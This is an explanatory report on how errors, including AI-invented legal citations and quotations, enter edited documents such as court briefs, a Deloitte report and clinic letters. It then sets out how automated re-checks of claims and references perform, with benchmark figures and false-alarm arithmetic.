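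Lacey had lawyers from two firms. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, prepared an outline with the help of three AI tools (CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini) and sent it to K&L Gates without mentioning the tools. An associate at K&L Gates then used it to draft the brief. Nobody checked the cases from the outline before filing. The associate verified the cases he had found himself but assumed that someone had already checked the others. A K&L Gates partner presumed that Ellis George would check the citations, and Copeland assumed that somebody had.

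The lawyers filed three versions on the same day:

1. The first arrived at about noon. Wilner looked up several of the cases and ran into trouble with two. A long quotation credited to *National Steel Products* did not appear in that decision, and he could not find *Booth v. Allstate* at all. At about 4 pm he emailed the lawyers and asked them to check both.
2. The second arrived at roughly the same time as his email. An assistant described the only change as "cosmetic", a matter of where the screenshots sat on the page. But the *National Steel* quotation now had a string of garbled letters in the middle.
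3. The third arrived at about 6 pm. Copeland had supplied replacements for the two passages, and the associate had confirmed the new wording. He told Wilner that the citations had been "addressed and updated".

Wilner found that the third version still contained half a dozen AI errors. The lawyers later admitted that another case in the first version, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, appeared not to exist. They also admitted that a quotation about using legal privilege "as both a sword and a shield" was not in the decision they had cited.

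The K&L Gates partner swore he had been confident that the errors were probably limited to those Wilner had identified, which helps explain why others survived. But Wilner had looked up only some of the cases, so the two errors he found were just a sample. Finding two errors among a few cases should have made the lawyers suspicious of all 27.

The replacements also had problems. The *National Steel* quotation was now genuine, but the brief placed it on page 489. Wilner found it on page 483, and the lawyers' sworn corrections gave page 477. The brief had originally cited *Booth* for a sentence about the attitude of "California courts". It now cited an Arizona Supreme Court decision for that sentence, which Wilner thought might have relied partly on California law.

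In effect, the associate re-checked only the passages that had changed. That is reasonable if the rest of the text has already passed a check, but here much of it never had. A full check was feasible. When Wilner demanded an explanation, Copeland and the K&L Gates partner each went through every citation, and within three days they had listed ten that needed changes.

The second version failed for a different reason. Copeland blamed the garbled letters on a typing error and a fault during the upload, and he said his assistant had noticed the team working from several drafts at once. The error was introduced in an edit that somebody had labelled harmless. A program comparing the first two versions would have shown that the quotation had changed along with the screenshots.

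Wilner wrote that K&L Gates refiled the brief, while the K&L Gates partner swore that Copeland did. Wilner struck the briefs, refused the request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that the false authorities had persuaded, or at least intrigued, him until he tried to read them.

### Swapping an invented case for a real one

A correction can also replace an invented source with a real one that doesn't support the claim. This happened in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disciplined Mike Sethi and William Rounds, two California lawyers who represented a family seeking asylum.

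Their firm had unlicensed law graduates write the legal arguments. Sethi signed the briefs, and both lawyers told the court they did "not normally vet citations" when reviewing the graduates' work. The government's lawyers didn't flag any false citations in the opening brief. Rounds noticed two invented cases while preparing for the hearing, and Sethi then filed a Motion to Correct, calling them typographical errors.

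| In the opening brief | What the motion did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Eduardo v. Garland", cited to show that reports on conditions in a country can support a fear of persecution | Replaced it with *Udo v. Garland* | A real case that does not support the claim |
| "Lay v. Holder", cited for a claim about affidavits from absent witnesses | Replaced it with *Lai v. Holder* and changed "affidavits" to "corroboration" | A real case that does not support the claim |
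| "Lay v. Holder", cited again later | Nothing | The invented case remained |
| Quotation credited to *Kamalthas v. INS* | Nothing | The false attribution remained |
| Quotation credited to *Avendano-Hernandez v. Lynch* | Nothing | The false attribution remained |

*Udo* mentions country reports only once, to distinguish an earlier case in which they had "little probative value". *Lai* concerns an applicant who had not produced evidence from his wife, and it doesn't discuss how much weight to give absent witnesses. The judges suspected that Sethi had changed "affidavits" to "corroboration" because *Lai* never mentions affidavits, but *Lai* still didn't support the edited claim. *Udo* did partly work as a replacement for "Eduardo", which the brief had also cited for a legal standard that *Udo* recites.

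The two quotations and the second "Lay" are surviving errors. Bodart and colleagues would call the first two rows unsuccessful edits, because a new error replaced the old one. Sethi and Rounds conceded that their writers had probably used AI for the original brief, but nothing in the order suggests that an AI tool chose the replacements. The judges inferred that the lawyers had picked the real cases with the closest names to hide the source of the errors. The lawyers maintained that they had thought the new cases offered some support, "however marginal".

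The motive strongly affected the punishment, a $2,500 fine and a six-month suspension for each lawyer. The judges wrote that they might have been more lenient if the motion had admitted the use of AI. The motive matters less for a re-check. A program that looked up every case in the corrected brief would have flagged the leftover "Lay" but passed *Udo* and *Lai*, because both exist. The corrected brief would have done better on that check even though both claims still lacked proper support.

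When the judges read the sources cited in the reply brief, they found three more real cases that Sethi had misquoted or misdescribed. The family won their petition despite the false citations. Sethi also made the same swap, "Eduardo" for *Udo*, in another client's case after the judges ordered him to explain himself.

### Deloitte's replacement references

The Australian arm of Deloitte, a consulting firm, faced similar complaints about a report on a government system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations. Late editing seems to have introduced the errors in the first version. Deloitte (2025) told Australia's Department of Finance in a letter that staff had used AI tools at the end of the project to shorten an existing summary of a court case, complete the citations and format them to match a style guide. People reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

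Deloitte's investigation confirmed that its use of the tools had produced false citations. A selective policy might exempt citation formatting from a re-check because it seems like a surface edit. The letter contains no explanation of where an invented quotation from a judge came from, although the quotation concerned the same court case that the staff had used AI to summarise.

The client also read the report before its release. Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *TCF Assurance Review* (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve items three days before the date on the final report. Nine were about broken links, three were about page numbers, and none were about whether a source was real.

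Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, did question one, a book he had never heard of that was credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university. He concluded that it was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret", according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*. After a journalist found further errors, a senior official at the department asked Deloitte to check every reference and quotation. She also asked for a Deloitte partner's "personal assurance" that the firm would verify the new version before delivering it.

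The department published that version on 3 October 2025. Tadros and Karp report in *Deloitte to Refund Government After Admitting AI Errors in $440K Report* that Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewritten the reference list. Deloitte said in the new version that the changes did not affect its findings.

Eleven days later, *Deloitte AI Scandal* (Karp, 2025) reported that the corrected version contained new citation errors. Two academics cited in the replacement references questioned whether their work was relevant. Their complaints raised the concern that Deloitte had replaced nonexistent works with real ones that had little or nothing to do with welfare compliance.

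Academics can judge well whether their own work supports a claim, so this is good evidence that some replacements were doubtful. It doesn't show how many were, or whether a person or an AI tool chose them. Karp also doesn't report that any invented works remained. On the day his article appeared, Deloitte's chief executive said in the firm's *Apology* (2025) that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" for the original July report.

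On 3 February 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the corrected version with a third, "to address identified corrections", according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The notice doesn't list the corrections, so it isn't clear whether they were the ones the academics had asked for.

The released emails also show how a reference-by-reference check can miss this problem. They include a table that marks each reference as accurate or in need of review. Its notes mostly cover whether somebody could find the source and whether its details were right. One reference, for example, mixed up two authors' first names. A reference can pass these tests and still have nothing to do with the sentence it is meant to support.

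### New errors in the reply to the court

Sometimes the document meant to explain earlier errors contains new ones. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla described a lawyer, Steven Feldman, who submitted three faulty documents in one trademark case between June and August 2025.

The first was a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. A co-defendant's lawyer found that it cited at least 13 cases that did not exist and misquoted eight real ones, using words that did not appear in them. He told Feldman, who asked him to "run" a revised brief. Both the lawyer and Judge Failla took this as a request to check Feldman's citations. The lawyer refused, and Failla later refused to let Feldman replace the brief.

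The second document was Feldman's reply to Failla's order to explain the errors. In it he contrasted his own conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case about invented citations, and attributed to the decision a passage that isn't in it. Failla found the passage with a Google search, in an article about *Mata* on a law firm's website.

A few weeks later, with a hearing on his conduct already scheduled, Feldman submitted a third document, a proposed reply brief. It cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast" with the volume and page number of an unrelated criminal case. He needed a different *Himmelstein* case, which he had cited in an earlier letter.

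Feldman blamed editing or checking for all three. He said he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review, and that an automated citation check had introduced errors he mistook for corrections. He said he had deleted most of the citations from the second document to make it more personal and had forgotten to remove the quotation marks. The *Himmelstein* error, he said, had occurred during "a final verification of the citation string".

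Failla questioned Feldman under oath and didn't believe these explanations. If true, they would be three examples of errors introduced by a correction or a check. She concluded instead that he had used AI to produce the false citations and had never verified them. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client, largely because he kept filing unchecked citations after repeated warnings.

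The case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people edit a text, but better evidence that a warning doesn't make the next document reliable. Feldman knew the judge was scrutinising his citations and still submitted two more documents with false ones. Both were new texts, so even a perfect check of the first brief would not have covered them. The same thing happened in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a mortgage case that the New York State Bar Association describes. The lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. In his reply brief, he acknowledged "a serious error" but cited more invented cases, and his appeal papers contained 23 in all.

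Feldman's explanations also show why a person's memory is an unreliable record of when an error entered a text. In another New York case, a lawyer admitted using Microsoft's Copilot without reading the cases, then claimed that malware had altered a correct draft, and later withdrew that claim. Stored versions of each draft, like the diffs and hashes that Takano's hiring pipeline kept, would show at which step the false citation first appeared, so nobody would have to rely on the lawyer's word.

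### When the editing tool adds the error

Feldman's story about the citation checker may have been false, but what he described is possible. Two authors with less reason to invent an excuse say that AI tools added errors during editing.

In an interview with 林 (2026) for *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, a Chinese article about AI and a crisis in biomedical research, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, said he had used an AI chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that chatbots invent references, so he checked every citation. After several rounds of revision and checking, the journal's editor questioned a citation the chatbot had inserted. The cited work did not exist, and Topaz had missed it. The experience led him to screen large numbers of biomedical papers for invented references.

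Topaz doesn't say whether the false reference appeared before or after his last check. If it appeared afterwards, he submitted a version he hadn't checked, and repeating the check would probably have caught the error. If it was already there, the check failed and might have failed again. A simpler test would have helped in either case. Polishing shouldn't add sources, so a program could have compared the reference lists from before and after polishing and shown him any new entry.

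*The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth, had far more editing. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) is his own account of what happened. The book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and its editors and proofreaders challenged some of the citations. Five days after it came out in May 2026, a *New York Times* reporter phoned him about a quotation whose source he could not trace. Rosenbaum now counts 26 quotations that failed verification.

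He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language, and he disclosed this in the acknowledgments. He says the AI "fixed" some of the quotations during editing. He gave this account nearly five months after the newspaper exposed the errors, and he has an interest in how readers see them. He doesn't say which of the 26 it changed or at what stage, and some may have been false from the first draft. The tracked changes might settle the question, but only for edits made with tracking on.

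His explanation of why the false quotations survived is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on where they came from. He and his editors removed dead links and quotations without a source because these were easy to spot, but some of the false quotations read well and stayed in. The earlier arithmetic predicts this pattern when reviewers can't see certain errors.

Finding those errors requires comparing the manuscript with an outside source. One of the false quotations was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher. For the new edition, Rosenbaum corrected the quotation and then texted Swisher to confirm it.

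## How edited text is checked again, and what the checks miss

A re-check can compare the quotations in a book like Rosenbaum's, or the claims in a clinic letter, with their sources before release. This is how one might work on Mr Hall's letter, from the moment the doctor finishes typing:

| Step | What happens to the letter | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the edited version | The system locks the text and computes its hash | Rules |
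| 2. Compare it with the draft | The program lists "right" → "left", "5 mg" → "10 mg" and "see him again" → "review him" | Rules |
| 3. Split changed passages into single claims | One sentence becomes "Mr Hall takes ramipril", "the dose is 10 mg", "he takes it once a day" and "it is for high blood pressure" | Model |
| 4. Find evidence for each claim | The program fetches the remark about the left knee and the ramipril line in the medication record | Search program, often with a model |
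| 5. Test support | The recording supports "left", but the medication record contradicts "10 mg" | Model, or a rule where the source has named fields |
| 6. Look up citations | The letter has none | Rules and databases |
| 7. Compare numbers and names across the document | No other sentence mentions a right knee | Rules |
| 8. Record the verdict | The system stores each result with its evidence and the hash | Rules |

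Freezing the letter matters because a doctor who keeps typing during the check would get a result for an outdated version. Comparing the letter with the draft shows where to look first, but step 7 has to cover the whole letter because an edit to one sentence can make another wrong.

For deletions, the program can run the test in reverse. It checks whether the new text still contains the claims made in the deleted words, and shows the doctor any that are missing.

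### Splitting, searching and judging

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two ways of having a model answer questions from documents, gives its instructions for splitting text into claims. Each claim must state one fact and make sense alone, so the model doing the splitting has to replace pronouns with names. This could expose the error in the letter about Mr Hall's operation, where reordering two sentences made "this" refer to ramipril instead of aspirin. The model would have to write "Mr Hall should stop ramipril", which contradicts the source.

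The same instructions tell the model to skip hedges. This is a poor choice for a re-check, though it may suit a question-answering test. A reviewer who deletes "possible" from "possible fracture" has changed the diagnosis, but a splitter that ignores hedges would produce the same claim before and after the edit.

Splitting an answer into separate claims doesn't always make checking more accurate. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared LLM judges that worked claim by claim with judges that read the whole answer. Reading the whole answer was more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other three. Splitting seems to help more with long summaries that contain a single wrong detail. For a short edited sentence, a system could reasonably test the sentence whole and split it only to show the doctor which part failed.

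Checks can also fail because the evidence is hard to find. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested models on 1,913 Japanese claims and found that scores fell when a model had to locate the relevant content in longer sources or across several sources. A ramipril dose is on one line of the medication record, but a remark about side effects could be anywhere in a twenty-minute recording. If the search misses the remark, even a perfect judge will call a true sentence about it unsupported.

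At step 5 the model gives one of three main verdicts. The instructions in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* define a claim as supported if the passages state or unambiguously imply every factual element in it, contradicted if they directly conflict with it, and unsupported if they don't address it at all. When the researchers sent the same requests again, 10% to 14% of the verdicts changed. The system should therefore store the first verdict and the passage it was based on, since a second run on an unchanged letter might give a different verdict.

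Citation checks need a separate outcome for failed lookups, because otherwise they would report a network fault as a missing source. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of AI advice on orthodontics, separates references that its program verified, references it searched for and could not retrieve, and references it never assessed because the request failed. Even a completed search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a reference was fabricated, because the work may exist outside the databases searched.

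### How a true addition can pass

The doctor's sentence "The knee is swollen" fails step 5 because she felt the swelling but didn't mention it aloud, so the original source doesn't support it. She can fix this by attaching evidence, such as a note that she examined the knee that day and felt fluid around the joint. The source and the note together support the sentence, so it passes.

If any note were enough, she could also attach "dose confirmed" to "10 mg" and send the wrong dose through. The rule therefore needs a second condition:

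pass c if (T and e) ⊨ c, and not T ⊨ ¬c

The swollen knee meets both conditions, because nothing in the recording or the medication record contradicts it. "10 mg" fails the second condition, because the medication record lists 5 mg. The warning stays until somebody corrects the letter, updates the record or overrides the check.

A doctor's note explaining her addition is weaker evidence than a chart entry, because it comes from the person whose claim is being checked. The note is still useful because it shows that she made the addition on purpose and how she knew, and a typing mistake would come with no such note. For "He had surgery on this knee in 2019", she could attach the chart entry itself, and the program could read it.

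The checking program has to read the source attached to a claim to tell whether it supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had 11 models back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, then had other models judge whether the quotations supported the claims. One judge, GPT-5-mini, rated between 33% and 77% of each model's claims as fully supported, and nearly all as at least partly supported. When a claim wasn't fully supported, it usually added something that wasn't in the quotation. A doctor could make the same mistake by writing "successful surgery" and attaching an entry that records only the operation and its date.

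Attaching evidence also makes the reviewer look at it. The lawyers who replaced the invented "Eduardo" with *Udo v. Garland* would have had to find a passage in *Udo* that supported their sentence about country reports, and there wasn't one.

### How accurately models judge support

Researchers often test these checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so guessing scores 50%.

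In November 2026 the best checkers scored about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that their own program scored 79.51% on 29,320 claims, and the best published model averaged 79.45%. GauntletScore runs each claim through two fast models, adds a slower third model unless both confidently rate the claim as supported, and counts a contradiction only when two models agree. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the program, but they stopped changing it before the test and released its answers, so anyone can recompute the score.

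The average conceals large differences between kinds of text. "Single model" here is one of GauntletScore's two fast models, working alone:

| Source and text | Supported claims accepted: GauntletScore | Single model | Unsupported claims caught: GauntletScore | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles and summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 95% | 97% | 58% | 37% |
| Conversations and summaries (TofuEval-MediaSum) | 91% | 98% | 58% | 47% |
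| Meetings and summaries (TofuEval-MeetingBank) | 88% | 97% | 73% | 65% |
| Documents and long answers (LFQA) | 90% | 95% | 89% | 75% |
| Average of all 11 datasets | 82% | 89% | 77% | 67% |

A clinic letter summarises a conversation, so the second and third rows are the nearest match. In those rows, the single model missed 53% and 35% of the unsupported claims, respectively. The news summaries also resemble an edited letter, in that most of each summary is right but one detail, such as a time or quantity, is wrong. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims in this group, and the single model caught 21. GauntletScore was right about 15 claims in this group that the single model got wrong, and eight of those depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time.

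Comparing numbers by rule isn't fully reliable either. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source after the models have answered. It correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. These were about 0.5% of each kind across the whole collection, so the rule barely distinguished between them. Such a rule can easily go wrong on free text, where the same amount may be written as "1,500 mg" or "1.5 g". A medication record is easier to check because the dose is in a known field.

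A bigger model may not be worth the money for checking citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, and the confidence intervals for their scores on factual support all overlapped. However, the answers counted as correct came from a panel of six LLM judges, so the test would not reveal a mistake that most of the panel shared.

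The LLM judge in Takano's hiring study scored better. It was right about 18 of 20 résumés (90%), but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The judge flagged 15 of the 16 résumés that contained a problem. It also wrongly flagged one of the four clean résumés, but four is too few to estimate how often it raises false alarms. The judge only had to say whether a résumé contained any problem, which is easier than finding each one.

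Four of the 20 résumés had already been through human review, and the judge and the human checker agreed on all four. This agreement is weak evidence because Takano did both the reviewing and the checking, and could easily have missed the same error twice.

### Rewriting 28 papers

The November 2026 study *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* comes closest to a real re-check, because it compared an edited version with the original. Its main subject was whether different models prefer the same revisions of scientific papers, so it first needed revisions that changed only the presentation. GPT-6-Luna wrote them under strict instructions to preserve every fact and hedge. Each revision then had to pass two checks:

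- A rule-based check required the numbers, equations, citations, cross-references, headings and tables to stay the same.
- A second model, GPT-6.1-Sol, compared the two versions and judged whether the meaning, strength, scope and attribution of the claims had stayed the same.

None of the 28 whole-paper rewrites in the pilot passed. Some had changed the paper's claims about how new the work was, and others reported something the researchers intended to do as something they had done. When the model rewrote one paragraph at a time, 70.5% of the edits passed.

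Much of that difference may come from length. If each rewritten paragraph has a 70.5% chance of passing, independently of the others, a document with ten of them has about a 3% chance of passing (0.705^10). A rule that holds back the whole document for one failed paragraph will therefore stop nearly every heavily edited text, even when most of the edits are sound.

One of the researchers then audited 99 revisions that had passed, without seeing the checkers' verdicts. All 20 single-paragraph edits and all 59 versions that combined several edits were valid. These results are still compatible with true failure rates of up to 14% for the single-paragraph edits and 5% for the combined versions. Of the other 20 revisions, which each deleted a piece of evidence, six (30%) were invalid. These six had left a stray connecting word, an empty heading or a count of experiments that no longer matched,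 and two had also removed more than one result.

The audit had a single rater and covered only edits that had passed the checks, so it doesn't show how many of the rejected edits were fine. In a separate, less reassuring exercise, Claude Opus 5.5, a model from another company, re-judged a sample and agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol 86.6% of the time. The same researcher examined 30 items that GPT-6.1-Sol had accepted and Claude had rejected, and found 13 of them invalid. A second checker from a different provider can evidently find errors that the first misses, but some errors may still get past both.

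All of these edits came from a model meant to preserve the meaning. A doctor who adds a diagnosis changes the meaning on purpose, so a check for unchanged meaning would reject her most valuable edits. The check suits copy-editing and translation better, because the reviewer isn't supposed to add anything.

### Reading the text again in a fresh session

A cheaper idea is to ask a model to reread the finished text and list anything wrong. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether it matters if the model remembers writing the text. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under several conditions. F1 combines the share of errors the model found with the share of its findings that were right:

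| Who reviewed the text | Errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session that saw only the text | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session that also saw the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its small lead over a single same-session review was not statistically significant. The first version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but the corrected version excludes one run whose records Song could not verify.

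Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors, which matters more here than how the reviews ranked. The reviewers had an open-ended request and no source to compare the text with. The support checkers on LLM-AggreFact, which compared one claim with one document at a time, caught two to three times as large a share, though the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison. A wrong dose in Mr Hall's letter is an extreme case of the problem of reviewing without a source, because a model given only the letter has no evidence that 10 mg of ramipril is wrong.

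### Looking up references

A citation is easier to check than most sentences, because large databases list what exists. The biggest published example is Maxim Topaz's audit of biomedical papers, which followed his own experience with an invented reference. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, describe how the system worked:

1. It extracted 125.6 million references from about 2.5 million papers and kept the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in a medical database.
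2. It fetched the record for each identifier and compared its details with what the paper had printed.
3. Fixed patterns removed mismatches that came from faulty text extraction, and a language model removed others, such as loosely abbreviated titles.
4. It searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

If none of the four had the cited work, the system classed the reference as fabricated. If one of them did, it classed the error as a wrong identifier. The system found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In early 2026, one paper in 277 had at least one fabricated reference.

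Three people checked a sample of 500 entries without seeing the system's answers. They found that its precision was 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it flagged as fabricated were fabricated. They could not tell from the sample how many fabrications the system missed. The check also left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, mostly websites, books and reports. Deloitte's invented book would have been in that group.

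*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) also measured misses, using 2,526 references that were either real or contained a known error. Looking up the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, caught only 22% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory, caught 92% but wrongly flagged 16%. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% and wrongly flagged 70%. These models are no longer the newest, but *CiteAudit* (2026) also found a trade-off between catching bad references and wrongly flagging real ones. In its tests, GPT-5.2 flagged no real references but missed many altered ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the most altered references but wrongly flagged many real ones.

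When Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 search databases, it caught 99% of the bad references, but its false alarm rate rose to 43%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although every database lacks some real papers. A two-stage system, which used a rule-based tool first and a model only for uncertain cases, also caught 99%, with a false alarm rate of 4%. Kim and colleagues built the rule-based tool alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit on performance.

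Almost every model had the most trouble detecting swapped authors and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. People can introduce both errors while tidying a reference list. Many models also tended to wrongly flag papers published after their training ended. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on recent work. This is a problem for re-checks because a knowledgeable reviewer might add a recent paper that was missing from the drafting model's training data.

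*The Lancet*'s journals screen references automatically when a paper arrives and cross-check them again during editing, according to *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), an interview with deputy editor Sabine Kleinert. Kleinert said that existing tools still can't reliably recognise the most realistic AI-made references.

None of these lookups tests whether a real work supports the sentence that cites it, so *Udo* and *Lai* would pass them all. *CitePrism* (Mahesh, Gowda and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that compares the sentence around each citation with the cited work's abstract and scores the work's relevance for an editor to review. In a trial on one engineering manuscript with 104 references, the prototype flagged every citation that people had judged irrelevant, along with some relevant ones. Such a tool might have flagged Deloitte's replacement references, but it would be less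 likely to flag *Udo*, a relevant asylum case that doesn't support the claim.

### Human slips and machine errors

Most of these tests use errors that models made or that researchers planted. A re-check has to find errors that editors made, and those can look different.

Translation researchers noticed this before the current generation of AI systems. Lin, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Correction of Human Translations*, collected 35,261 English–German sentences that professionals had translated and more senior colleagues had reviewed. They compared the corrected errors with errors in machine translations from a 2021 competition. The human figures are ranges because the sentences came from three companies:

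| Share of faulty sentences with this kind of error | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward or unnatural wording | 74% | 0–22% |
| Mismatch with the source | 5% | 22–70% |
| Departure from the customer's preferred terms or style | 6% | 7–40% |
| Grammar | 6% | 2–41% |
| Typos | 16% | 13–22% |

One human translation, for example, left out the model number of a computer processor. The sentence still read smoothly, so a checker could find the error only by comparing it with the English original.

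Lin and colleagues then trained two correction models that differed only in their early training data. One used machine translations, and the other used sentences with artificial slips, such as missing or repeated letters and words. The second model did better on the human errors from all three companies (28.4 against 23.3, 75.5 against 71.8, and 7.2 against 5.8 on a 100-point scale). An existing system built to correct machine errors did worse than both because it changed too much text that was already right. These models were small by today's standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current LLM judge would perform.

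Newspaper corrections show a similar gap. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*. In 23 cases, the writer had typed a word by its sound and picked the wrong characters, much as an English writer might put "Clark" instead of "Clarke". In 15, a number had the wrong scale, such as two tons instead of 20,000 tons. In 11, the unit or period was wrong, such as a barrel instead of a gallon. These three kinds of error make up 21% of the corrections. Among 620 false answers in two collections of model errors, the researchers found only one error of these kinds.

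A team that tuned its check on those collections would have almost no examples of a misplaced decimal point. The team could adjust the check until it performed well and never learn that it accepts "25 mg" where the text should say "2.5 mg".

Iwamoto and colleagues also planted these kinds of human error in newspaper articles and asked models to find them. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 52% using only its own knowledge, so it would probably do better with a source to check against.

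*HalluPeer* (2026) trained a model on artificial errors in scientific peer reviews, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews that contained 20 genuine mistakes by reviewers. The model found all 20, so training on artificial errors can prepare a checker for real ones. But it also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the correct material. If each mistake was in a different review, that is about 250 false alarms for 20 errors.

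The simplest safeguard is to test a check on the kinds of errors it will have to catch before relying on it. A clinic that stores its edits could plant typical slips in old letters, such as "left" swapped for "right", a similar drug name or a missing decimal point, and count how many the check catches.

### What happens to 1,000 edited passages

Even a good check gives many wrong warnings when most edits are fine. In an invented example, reviewers edit 1,000 passages and introduce errors into 60 of them. The check finds 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the other passages, so 94 of its 142 warnings are wrong.

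| | Introduced error | No introduced error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check gives a warning | 48 | 94 | 142 |
| Check passes it | 12 | 846 | 858 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The check catches 48 errors, misses 12 and raises 94 false alarms, so only 34% of its warnings are right. But it reduces the share of passages with errors from 6% before the check to 1.4% among those it lets through. If doctors change four passages per letter, they will see a false alarm in roughly every third letter.

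In the symbols of the earlier cost rule, where p is the chance of an error, d the share of errors the check finds and a the false-alarm rate, the share of warnings that are right is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·a)

The invented rates can be replaced with the ones that Hobbs and Hinson measured, on the generous assumption that the checkers do as well on human edits:

| Checker | Errors caught (of 60) | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
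|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, average of 11 datasets | 40 | 102 | 28% |
| GauntletScore, average of 11 datasets | 46 | 170 | 21% |
| GauntletScore, news summaries only | 35 | 47 | 43% |

GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy, but on average a smaller share of its warnings would be right. Balanced accuracy gives correct and incorrect passages equal weight, but edited text has about 16 correct passages for every incorrect one. An organisation choosing a check should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate as well.

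The rarer the errors, the larger the share of warnings that are false alarms. Kim and colleagues calculate that at a realistic rate of 2% bad references, one in every six to ten warnings from the best independent checkers would be correct, and fewer than one in 35 from the checker that flags too readily most often. Topaz said false alarms were the hardest technical problem in his audit, and his system needed many filters to limit them. If it had wrongly flagged 0.1% of its 97.1 million references, it would have produced about 97,000 false alarms, compared with the 4,046 references it finally reported.

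A clinic can also filter warnings by showing one only when two checks agree. With the invented rates and two fully independent checks, false alarms would fall from 94 to about nine, while errors caught would fall from 48 to 38. However, two language models that read the same transcript are unlikely to be independent. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 47 would remain. A second check is more useful if it works differently, for example by comparing the dose with the medication record while a model compares the sentence with the recording.

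## What happens when an edit fails the check

Suppose Mr Hall's doctor also adds "The knee is swollen" to her letter, and the re-check gives two warnings. The first is that nobody mentions swelling in the recording, and the second is that the medication record lists 5 mg of ramipril where the letter has 10 mg. The warning about the knee is a false alarm, because the doctor felt the swelling but didn't say so aloud. The warning about the dose is correct. The clinic doesn't know which warning to trust until somebody looks into them, so it needs a way of handling failed checks that works tolerably well for both false alarms and real errors.

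### Six things a clinic can do with the letter

| Route | "The knee is swollen" (false alarm) | "10 mg" (real error) |
|---|---|---|
| Block release | A correct sentence holds up the letter | The wrong dose goes nowhere, but nobody has fixed it |
| Return it to the reviewer | She attaches a note of her examination | She sees both doses and corrects the letter |
| Return it to a model | The model may delete a true finding it can't confirm | The model can restore "5 mg" if it also gets the medication record |
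| Ask a second person | A colleague who wasn't in the room has to ask her | A colleague can compare the letter with the record |
| Override with a reason | The correct sentence goes out | The wrong dose goes out too |
| Withdraw the letter | The physiotherapist never learns about the swelling | Nobody prescribes from the wrong dose, but nobody gets the referral either |

Blocking an edit that fails the check only delays the decision about what to release. A letter about a sore knee can wait a day, but a hospital discharge letter or a storm warning may do more harm by arriving late than by containing a small mistake. Each block therefore needs a deadline and a named person who has to act before then.

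The reviewer is usually the best person to ask first. Only she knows about the swelling, and the dose warning shows the two figures side by side, so she doesn't have to reread the text to find her own mistake.

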